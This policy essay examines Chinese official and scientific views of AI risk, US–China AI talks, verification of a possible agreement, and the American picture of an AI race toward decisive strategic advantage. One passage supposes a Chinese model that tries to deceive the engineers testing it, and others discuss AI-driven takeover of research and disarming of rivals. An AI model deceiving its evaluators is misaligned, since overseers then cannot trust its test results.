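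### The "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an article that went much further than Chen had, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

English speakers have mostly translated 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion", the term for runaway recursive self-improvement. Some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst". The usual Chinese term for the runaway process is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 means an explosion like that of a bomb. 爆发 can describe a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of a war, but also any sudden surge, such as a boom in sales. It is therefore unclear from the phrase alone whether its author meant recursive self-improvement.

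The warning about human survival is just as grave in either translation, but the choice between them affects what Beijing might be willing to discuss. A government might want limits on AI that does AI research if it is worried about runaway self-improvement, or better testing of finished models if it is worried about a general surge in ability.

Readers also disagree about how much authority the article has. Some think senior Party editors would not print a warning about human survival unless the leadership was at least comfortable with it. Others think the article gives only the journal's own view and announces no change of policy. It did not call for slowing AI development. *Qiushi* prints essays by scholars as well as Xi's speeches, so publication there alone doesn't show whether the leadership shares the article's view. The same warning in a speech by Xi or a Central Committee document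 would be stronger evidence.

Three days after the *Qiushi* article appeared, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control. Zhong had used the same formula in July, so Xi was not necessarily echoing the article. The article may show that the Party now tolerates a more alarming description of the danger, but so far it does not show that the leadership has decided to do anything new about it.

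### China's proposals for global governance

China's most ambitious proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi announced it at the July conference, the day after 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that China also promised 5,000 training places over five years, an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries, and cooperation centres with groupings such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

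Earlier proposals include a Global AI Governance Initiative, a United Nations resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and a plan for international cooperation modelled on AI Plus. Most of these would help more countries use AI, and none of the measures Xinhua credits to China would stop anyone from training a larger model. The new organisation's stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up. It might write rules later, and China would have more influence over those rules than over any written in Geneva or New York.

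These offers are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about limits on frontier AI. They have substance, since training places and weather systems cost money, but a government that wanted customers for Chinese AI or votes at the United Nations would make them too.

### What each side said in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Washington in September. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so an American official who says it may be talking about an ordinary chatbot.

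The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ much more. The American account comes mainly from Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose television interview AsiaOne covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is a Xinhua report, which Guangming Online republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

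| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Trump: they agreed to do "joint guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks |
| Military AI | Bessent: they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Bessent: no autonomous AI in major military actions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
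| Chips | Bessent: the H200 is still the best Nvidia chip China may buy | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Bessent: another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December | An "action plan" for the whole relationship |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" when Xi speaks, "super intelligence" when Trump does |

Xinhua wrote that the two sides "agreed" to draw up the action plan, but only that Xi said they "should" coordinate on AI. Diplomats choose such words carefully, so the Chinese text commits Beijing to a plan for relations in general and to nothing specific on AI. This doesn't contradict Bessent, because official summaries leave a lot out.

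Bessent's own account is also unclear. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a single target. Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should begin without a human. Under the second version, a general could order an attack and let machines choose all the targets. Bessent had also just returned from a trip whose success he wanted to advertise.

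Both governments confirmed the September channel, so it deserves more confidence than the November guardrails. Outsiders will be able to check the action plan. If it includes a sentence on military AI, Bessent was probably describing a real understanding. If it doesn't mention AI, Trump may have mistaken a polite remark for a promise.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls would test the truce. Beijing would probably raise the controls in any serious negotiation about limiting AI, because Chinese officials would see an agreement that capped Chinese computing and left the American controls in place as a second set of controls.

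### Four explanations for the talk of risk

Chinese leaders might talk about the dangers of AI because they fear those dangers, worry about the Party's control, want China to look responsible, or want time to catch up. More than one of these reasons could apply, and they may differ among officials.

The best evidence of sincere concern comes from scientists. Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum in July that there had always been a risk that AI would replace people and cause their extinction, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). In January he discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In April Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president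 of Baidu, met Western colleagues in London. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) says the scientists signed a joint statement there warning that within a year, groups with little technical skill might have some of the cyberattack methods of states.

These scientists gain little by exaggerating, and some have access to officials. Their opinions show that some people near the leadership are sincerely concerned and that the Party lets its main newspaper print such concerns, but not that Xi shares them.

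Chen's essay and the history of Chinese regulation both support the second explanation, fear for Party control. Regulation began with political content and only later turned to other dangers. An AI that did not obey its makers would not obey the Party either, so a leader who cared only about staying in power could still want to prevent loss of control.

Diplomatic positioning explains the setting of Xi's speech, the offers to developing countries and Zhong's complaint about American carelessness. As long as Trump rejects global rules, China can present itself as the responsible power and call for cooperation without naming a limit it would accept.

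It is also plausible that Beijing is playing for time. Yang (2026) admits in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a *Qiushi* magazine, that China still depends on foreigners for its most advanced training chips and that its researchers are used to following others. Yet Zhou (2026) argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap with American models keeps narrowing, and cites a Chinese model that came fourth of 189 in an independent ranking. A country that is behind but catching up would benefit if the country in the lead paused.

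But if Beijing talked about risk to slow the Americans down, it should have welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow down, and instead it attacked him. Zhong ruled out any refusal to develop AI, and the November *Qiushi* article didn't ask anyone to pause, which also count against reading the talk of risk as a delaying tactic. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Amodei wanted democratic countries to agree among themselves first and warned against losing their lead. Beijing could object to those terms and still welcome a pause on better ones.

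### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Domestic rules | Testing of models | Compute limits | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Rules against dangerous abilities, even at some cost to growth | Tests for loss of control that can stop a release | Accepts limits on China if Washington accepts the same | Proposes ways to check and allows some inspection |
| Fear for Party control | Strict rules on content, agents and tools for organising | Tests for forbidden answers, hacking and disobedience | Cares more about who uses the chips than how many | Wants close control at home but no foreigners near Chinese systems |
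| Diplomatic positioning | Little change | Publicity with few consequences | General words, no numbers | Support in principle, details left to the United Nations |
| Winning time | Light rules for the best laboratories | Light or secret tests | Limits that mainly bind the leader | A pause now, with checks later |

Outsiders can already check some of the predictions about rules and testing. The CAC's tests of new models now cover loss of human control as well as political content. A government interested only in its image would have little reason to run tests that foreigners hardly notice. The new tests are evidence that positioning isn't the whole explanation, but they are consistent with both sincere concern and fear for Party control.

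Suppose a Chinese model was politically obedient and commercially promising, but tried to deceive the engineers testing it. A regulator worried mainly about content would probably approve it, while one worried about loss of control would hold it back, so the decision would help to distinguish the two. Outsiders might learn of it from a company's delayed launch or from Chinese researchers.

Nobody can yet check the predictions about compute limits, because neither government has made the other a serious offer. If an offer set the cap so high that only American companies had enough chips to reach it, Beijing could accept without giving anything up, so its acceptance would be almost worthless as evidence that it is willing to limit AI development. Acceptance would be much more credible evidence if the cap forced Chinese laboratories to cancel training runs they could otherwise carry out.

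Beijing's response to verification proposals would be even more informative. Governments that intend to keep an agreement may still dislike inspectors, who could steal commercial secrets or learn which data centres to attack. China's leaders have been particularly secretive about nuclear weapons, but they have let international inspectors into chemical plants since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Beijing refused every proposal for checking an AI agreement and offered none of its own, the case that its concern about AI risk is sincere would become much weaker.

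### The case that Beijing would cheat

An agreement that froze both countries where they are would leave China in second place in the technology its leaders care about most. China could evade the freeze with a secret project, and it is well equipped to run one because it has no free press or independent courts, and the Party can order engineers to keep quiet. Beijing has never disclosed how many nuclear warheads it has. Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, but it later deployed missiles there. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan, which suggests that it might also use an AI agreement as leverage in other disputes.

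Chinese leaders might also cheat because they expected Americans to. The next president could withdraw from any agreement Trump signed, and American companies might carry on in secret. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over much of his own job. He keeps working because other companies would build the same models without him, and he feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He particularly distrusts Anthropic. Liu does not speak for the government, but if officials reasoned as he does, they would break an agreement that they wanted both sides to keep.

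### The case that Beijing would comply

Being behind can also be a reason to comply. American companies have more chips and could pull further ahead if the race goes on. An agreement would prevent that, and Beijing would put the agreement at risk by cheating. Beijing would want some of the same limits anyway, because it doesn't want private companies to build systems that the Party can't control. It could enforce them, too, because only a few Chinese companies have enough chips to train a frontier model, and the government showed between 2020 and 2022 that it was willing to cripple whole industries.

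Inspectors wouldn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is meant to last ten years, and that each year is worth 2 points to Beijing if it complies and 3 if it cheats. Once inspectors catch it cheating, the race resumes and the remaining years are worth nothing. Complying for all ten years is worth 20 points. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching a cheat each year, cheating is worth about 19.5 points on average, so Beijing does slightly better by complying. If the chance is only 5 percent, cheating is worth about 24 points, so Beijing does better by cheating.

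The calculation assumes that Beijing couldn't gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If a secret project could produce an AI that made China dominant for good, later punishment wouldn't matter, and even a small chance of success might be worth the risk. Bessent has argued that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's nuclear and cyber capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts this, and that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe. But he thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to race whatever the other does.

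Whether Beijing can be trusted to keep an agreement therefore depends partly on what its leaders believe about AI. They have little reason to risk a deal for a few months' secret progress if they see AI as a tool for improving many industries, but they would have a strong reason if they came to share Bessent's view that superintelligence would decide everything. An American official who persuaded them of that view might make them less likely to keep a deal.

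### What happened with the ozone treaty

China's record on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gives some support to both sides. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change. The treaty's fund gave it $150 million to close its factories making CFCs, the chemicals that did the most damage. In 2007 China stopped making them for nearly all uses, more than two years ahead of its deadline.

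In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had already spoken to Chinese foam manufacturers, who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Beijing sent inspectors and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region were back to roughly their earlier level.

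Nobody has shown that China's leaders ordered or approved the cheating. Small firms wanted to save money, and local officials failed to stop them. So China broke the rules for several years even though its leaders probably meant to follow them. The leadership dealt with the problem after foreigners exposed it, and it is hard to know how long the cheating would have continued otherwise.

An AI agreement would be harder to keep than the ozone agreement. The ozone fund paid China to comply, substitutes for CFCs were available, and making more CFCs than the United States would not have given China any power over it. The gas also drifted across the border, so scientists could measure it without Beijing's permission. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Inspectors would have far fewer suspects, though, because small workshops could use CFC-11 to make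 foam but can't train a frontier model.

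## Projecting one country's fears onto another

Inspectors could settle some arguments about whether Beijing was keeping an AI agreement. Without inspectors, outsiders have to guess much of what Chinese leaders think about AI. People who guess about a foreign government tend to rely on what they would do in its place, or on a stereotype of how foreigners behave.

### Two opposite errors

Mirror-imaging means assuming that another government thinks the way one's own does and values the same things. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* warns analysts about thoughts that begin "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy South Africa could use a nuclear weapon against,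 but the country went on to build six of them. India's new government won election in 1998 partly by promising to acquire nuclear weapons. Most American analysts took this for campaign talk and expected the threat of sanctions to deter India, so its nuclear tests that May surprised them.

The opposite error is to assume that the other side thinks completely differently. Johnston called this maximum difference imaging, and he suspects that relations between China and the United States are especially prone to it. Americans often describe the Chinese as masters of deception and long-term strategy, while Chinese writers often describe Americans as bent on hegemony and the Chinese as inherently peaceful.

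An analyst can make both mistakes at once by claiming that Beijing must be racing to build superintelligence, because any great power would, and that it is hiding the race, because deception is the Chinese way. The analyst first assumes that Chinese leaders share American beliefs about AI, then treats them as utterly foreign. The claim of deception also explains away any lack of evidence for a race, much as Pillsbury's theory of a concealed plan does.

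People also tend to explain a rival's acts by its character and their own by their circumstances. Heuer thinks Soviet leaders probably saw their invasion of Afghanistan as a response to Islamic nationalism spreading towards their border. Americans saw it as proof that the Soviet Union was expansionist by nature. When a rival does something welcome, the explanations switch. Egyptians said they made peace with Israel in 1979 because they were a peaceful people, while Israelis attributed the peace to Egypt's failing economy and weaker army.

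A rival can do little to improve its reputation when observers treat its threats as evidence of its character and its concessions as evidence only that it had no choice. An American who thinks this way will attribute a new Chinese data centre to ambition, and any Chinese acceptance of limits to a shortage of chips.

### "Too early to say"

In February 1972 Richard Nixon visited China and talked with its premier, Zhou Enlai. In the usual version of the story, someone asked Zhou about the effects of the French Revolution, and he replied that it was too early to say. Writers have repeated the line ever since as proof that Chinese leaders think in centuries.

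Nixon's interpreter on the trip, Chas Freeman, said in 2011 that Zhou was talking about the unrest in France in 1968, less than four years earlier. Campbell's *‘Too early to say’* (2011) reports that Freeman recalled a conversation about revolutions that had succeeded or failed, including the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Prague Spring of 1968. In a slightly different version, from a newspaper report reposted in Neatorama's *Too Soon to Tell* (2011), someone did ask about the French Revolution and the Paris Commune, and Zhou was confused because the students of 1968 had used the same terms. Zhou may therefore have been asked about 1789, even if he was answering about 1968.

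Freeman was recalling a conversation from 39 years earlier, so the details are uncertain, but he was there and had no obvious reason to invent a less striking version. He thought the myth had lasted because it "conveniently bolstered a stereotype", though he saw some truth in the stereotype.

Even the famous version of Zhou's remark would have been weak evidence, since a comment over a meal can't show how a government plans. Hardly anyone cites the Great Leap Forward as proof that Chinese leaders are impatient by nature. Yet Mao, Zhou's superior, had announced in 1957 that China would overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years, and he soon cut this to a few years. The Leap that followed led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

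### The game of Go

Go, or *weiqi*, is a board game in which two players place stones, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In *On China* (2011), Henry Kissinger wrote that chess players seek total victory, whereas Go players patiently encircle each other for a relative advantage. He thought this difference helped to explain Chinese strategy.

In *Wei Qi or Won't Xi*, Dickey doubts that the game of Go explains Chinese strategy. Outsiders don't know whether Chinese defence planners grew up playing Go, and skill at a board game does not qualify anyone to plan a war. The tactics that win at Go, such as deception and pressure, also win at Risk. Beijing's policy towards Taiwan has included military exercises, trade deals, limits on tourism and offers to the island's diplomatic partners. Dickey sees this as what any government does when it uses all its means to pursue a political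 goal, though a believer in the Go theory could call it encirclement.

Go is also popular in Japan, whose players dominated the game for most of the twentieth century. Yet in 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, hoping to cripple the American fleet in a single attack, which is how chess players would behave according to the theory. The Chinese play more *xiangqi* than Go. *Xiangqi* is a relative of chess in which a player wins by trapping the enemy general, so an analyst who started from it could predict that China would try to win with one decisive blow.

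### The social credit score

In 2014 the State Council published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020. Foreign journalists and politicians described a single score for every citizen, based on what people bought, who their friends were and what they said online. In October 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, called it "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

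Jeremy Daum of Yale, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University and Vincent Brussee, then at a German research institute, were among the researchers who read the regulations and studied the local trials. They found no such national score. Foreign accounts had merged several separate schemes.

| Scheme | Who ran it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | The Supreme People's Court | Stopped people who defied court judgments, often over debts, from buying plane and fast-train tickets |
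| Company records | Regulators | Shared information on fines, licences and unpaid taxes |
| City trials | Some local governments | Gave residents points, for example for volunteering, usually with small rewards |
| Sesame Credit | Ant Financial, a private company | Gave users a score that could spare them a deposit when they rented something |

The blacklists could be harsh. By the end of 2018, they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, and the journalist Liu Hu couldn't fly after losing a defamation case. But listing people who have defied a court is very different from scoring everyone's loyalty. Chinese people had also objected to scoring. When Suining county graded its residents from A to D in 2010, Chinese newspapers compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war. In December 2020, the State Council told officials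 to stop blacklisting people without a legal basis.

Chinese officials had encouraged the foreign accounts by promising that untrustworthy people would find it hard to take a single step. But the imagined score also looked a lot like Americans' worries at home about their own credit scores and how much technology companies knew about them, and China was a plausible place for these fears to come true.

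### Where the picture of an AI race came from

Many Americans now fear that China will build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world permanently. This picture comes mostly from American and British writing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its owner take control of the world. He was asking what any successful project might do, and his argument did not depend on anything about China. One of his precedents was the brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945.

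Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put China at the center of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. But he recommended planning for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort", because he expected advances in AI to convince Beijing of the technology's importance, just as they would convince Washington. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that another government will think like one's own, but it may be right, since some events would alarm almost any government.

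Aschenbrenner based his view of what Beijing would do with superintelligence on the Party's character, citing Mao's victims, the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats to Taiwan. These are strong evidence that the Party would use AI to control people it rules or claims to rule, but weaker evidence that it wants to rule everyone else. Aschenbrenner allowed that the Party might leave other countries alone.

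The idea soon reached official documents. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress to study relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against Racing to AGI*). In July 2025, the Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came between the two. It predicted a race but did not recommend one. In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that his country is falling behind, makes its AI companies work together and starts sending them to a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies later steal an American model. Mid-2026 has now passed with no public sign of such a programme. Beijing could have kept one secret, but the programme's apparent absence counts against the scenario's account of how Chinese leaders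 would react.

American companies and politicians have also used the race with China as an argument against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that giving up safety rules will give a country a lead over its rivals. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though the ban never became law. Its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That claim has some basis in China's 2017 plan, but wanting the world's leading AI industry is very different from wanting to rule the world with superintelligence.

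*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He is probably right about who promotes it. But Chinese officials can't debate strategy as openly as Americans do, so the lack of a Chinese version of the story is weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions than it would be in a freer country.

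### Decisive advantage and Chinese aims

The American picture combines a technical premise, that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, with a premise about Chinese aims. People often argue for one premise and assume the other.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the technical premise. AI takes over AI research, so the leader in AI pulls further ahead. The leader's AI then designs weapons or defences that nobody else can match, and the leader uses them to disarm its rivals.

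The first step has already partly happened. The second is at least plausible, because a lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If AI improves tenfold in a year, a country that is six months ahead has systems about three times as good as its rival's. If AI improves a hundredfold, they are ten times as good.

Analysts disagree about whether systems ten times as good could disarm a nuclear power. Some worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defence that stops every missile. Fearon, the political scientist who wrote about costly signals, thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. Abiri notes that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But people did most of the research in that period, and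 a lead may not shrink as fast once AI does it. Nobody has observed the later steps, so the case for them rests entirely on argument.

The premise about Chinese aims should rest on evidence from China, which so far points more to wide use of AI than to a sprint for AGI. But a government that believed the technical premise might race for fear of coming second, whatever its aims were.

Beijing would then have as much reason to fear an American superintelligence as Washington has to fear a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and to offer China a deal once Beijing knows it can't win. He promises that America would not interfere in China's affairs, but a Chinese strategist might wonder what would make America keep that promise.

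### The security dilemma

When one country arms to make itself safer, it usually makes others less safe. They arm in response, and the first country may end up in more danger than before. This can happen even if nobody wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, two states that mainly want security frighten each other into hostility, as many historians think happened before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and does so because others look weak, as Hitler did after Britain and France gave way at Munich in 1938. The right policy for one situation can be disastrous in the other.

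| What Beijing wants | If Washington races | If Washington shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly not to fall behind (spiral) | Beijing races too, and both are less safe | Both may slow down |
| To dominate (deterrence) | Washington may keep Beijing in check | Beijing may use the time to get ahead |

Jervis argued that people who disagree about these models are usually disagreeing about a particular rival's intentions. They also forget how their own country looks to the rival. He quotes John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state in the 1950s, who was sure that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew America was no threat. Someone who believes this will see every new Soviet missile as preparation for an attack.

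Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when others can't tell which one a state is preparing to do. AI could meet both conditions. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each government might think it was ahead or about to lose.

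A government that expected to lose for good might strike first. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that this would lead to war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they might risk war if they could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

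### Can talk of a race start one?

In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had fewer than 25. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who was trying to discourage another round of the arms race, said that the United States had built more than it needed because it had planned for a Soviet build-up that never came. He said that Moscow had then built more missiles partly in response, though the Soviet Union also had other reasons to build.

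Chinese planners pay attention to American ideas about AI. The White House published several reports on AI in late 2016. Chinese specialists studied them, and China's July 2017 AI plan resembled them in places. But Beijing had other reasons to act by then. In 2016, a huge Chinese audience watched AlphaGo, a program built by a Google-owned British company, beat one of the world's best Go players.

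Washington has talked loudly about an AI race for more than two years, and the public record still shows no Chinese sprint for AGI, so talk alone may have little effect. It could matter more if it convinced Chinese leaders that superintelligence would decide everything, or if scientists such as Zhu Songchun used it to persuade the government to launch a national programme. American actions probably matter more than talk, because Beijing cannot ignore a ban on chips and has to find a way round it.

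American actions have not always matched American rhetoric either. Washington has loosened its chip controls several times, which a government that wanted to win a race above all else would be unlikely to do. A Chinese analyst who judged American policy by the title of Trump's AI plan would be making the same mistake as Americans who judge China by a slogan.

### The view from Beijing

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed faulty maps and said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. Chinese officials rejected this explanation, and many people in China still can't believe that such an advanced air force made such a crude mistake. Some European newspapers later reported that the attack was deliberate, which the US government denied. Heuer describes a general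 tendency to see events as centrally planned when they may be the result of accident or confusion. Americans who assumed in 2023 that Xi had personally sent the spy balloon may have made the same error.

Some Chinese commentators see American proposals for AI safety as containment, an attempt by the leading country to keep China behind. They have evidence for this. Amodei has written that American and allied companies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". He has also written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage permanently. The Soviet Communist Party fell in 1991, and its Chinese counterpart has spent decades studying how to avoid the same fate.

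But containment doesn't explain why Amodei's plan for a slowdown begins by letting outside evaluators into American companies, why Johnson rejected a moratorium, or why Trump opposed worldwide rules. If safety were Washington's plan for holding China back, the president and the Speaker should support it. A Chinese official used to companies repeating the government's line may assume that Amodei speaks for Washington, which would be mirror-imaging. Someone who treats the whole subject as a trick by a hegemonic power makes the opposite mistake, since Amodei can be afraid of AI and also want America to stay ahead of China.

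### When "projection" is an excuse

People can also use the charge of projection to avoid looking at evidence. A claim that began as one country's fear may still be true of another. Americans may have been the first to write about using superintelligence to take over the world, but Chinese leaders can read what they wrote and agree with it.

In 2017 and 2018 journalists and researchers reported that China was detaining huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Police were using a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people for investigation. This sounded at least as much like dystopian fiction as the social credit score did. But researchers found building contracts and satellite photographs of the camps, and former detainees described them. Beijing at first denied that the camps existed, but soon admitted to running what it called vocational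 training centres. Nobody ever found a Chinese citizen with a national loyalty score. Since both stories matched Western fears, people could tell which was true only by checking the evidence.

The usual remedy for projection is strategic empathy, which means working out how a situation looks to a rival without necessarily approving of what the rival does. The historian Zachary Shore argued for it in *A Sense of the Enemy* (2014), and H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, later took up the term. McMaster is a hawk on China, so the idea's support is not limited to doves. Empathy can reveal that a rival is frightened, or that it wants something its opponents had not considered.

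Critics say it can excuse anything, because almost every aggressor claims to be responding to a threat. Germans have a mocking word, *Putinversteher* ("Putin-understander"), for people who find a defensive reason for whatever Russia does. Specialists can also adopt the point of view of the country they study. During the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, according to Heuer, the CIA's experts on the Soviet Union thought China was being provocative, while its China experts thought China was merely reacting to Russian arrogance.

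As with theories of a hidden plan, the answer is to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who thinks fear of the United States drives Beijing's AI policy should name an American concession that would reduce that fear and say what Beijing would then do differently.

### When to plan for the worst

A government doesn't have to be sure that a rival is hostile before it prepares. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing would use advanced AI against the United States, and that this would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared country but only 40 to a prepared one. Without preparation, the expected harm is 10 units. If the burden of preparing is equivalent to 2 units of harm, the expected total with preparation is 6 (2 plus 10 percent of 40), so preparing is worthwhile even though Beijing probably wouldn't use AI this way.

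The answer changes if preparing makes Beijing more likely to attack. If the chance rose from 10 to 30 percent, the expected loss would be 14, and America would have been better off doing nothing. In this example, preparing makes sense only if the chance stays below 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an effect that worst-case planners often leave out by treating the rival's hostility as fixed.

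The Soviet biological weapons programme shows both the value and the danger of assuming the worst. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, so people who trusted Moscow were wrong. But Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before defecting to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme. The Soviet assumption had helped justify years of work on weapons that endangered everyone, including the people of Sverdlovsk.

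Planning for the worst is soundest when a measure would be worth taking even against a friendly rival, doesn't threaten that rival, and is easy to reverse. Protecting American AI models from theft meets these tests fairly well. It would keep out criminals as well as Chinese spies, and it would take nothing from Beijing that it has a right to. Although Aschenbrenner describes AI development as a race, he considers this protection one of the most urgent tasks.

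A crash programme to reach superintelligence first does badly on the same tests. It would leave less time for safety research and be hard to stop once both countries had joined in. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race is self-defeating, because the beliefs that justify it also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner power over every other country, a nuclear-armed China would have a strong reason to stop America from getting it first.
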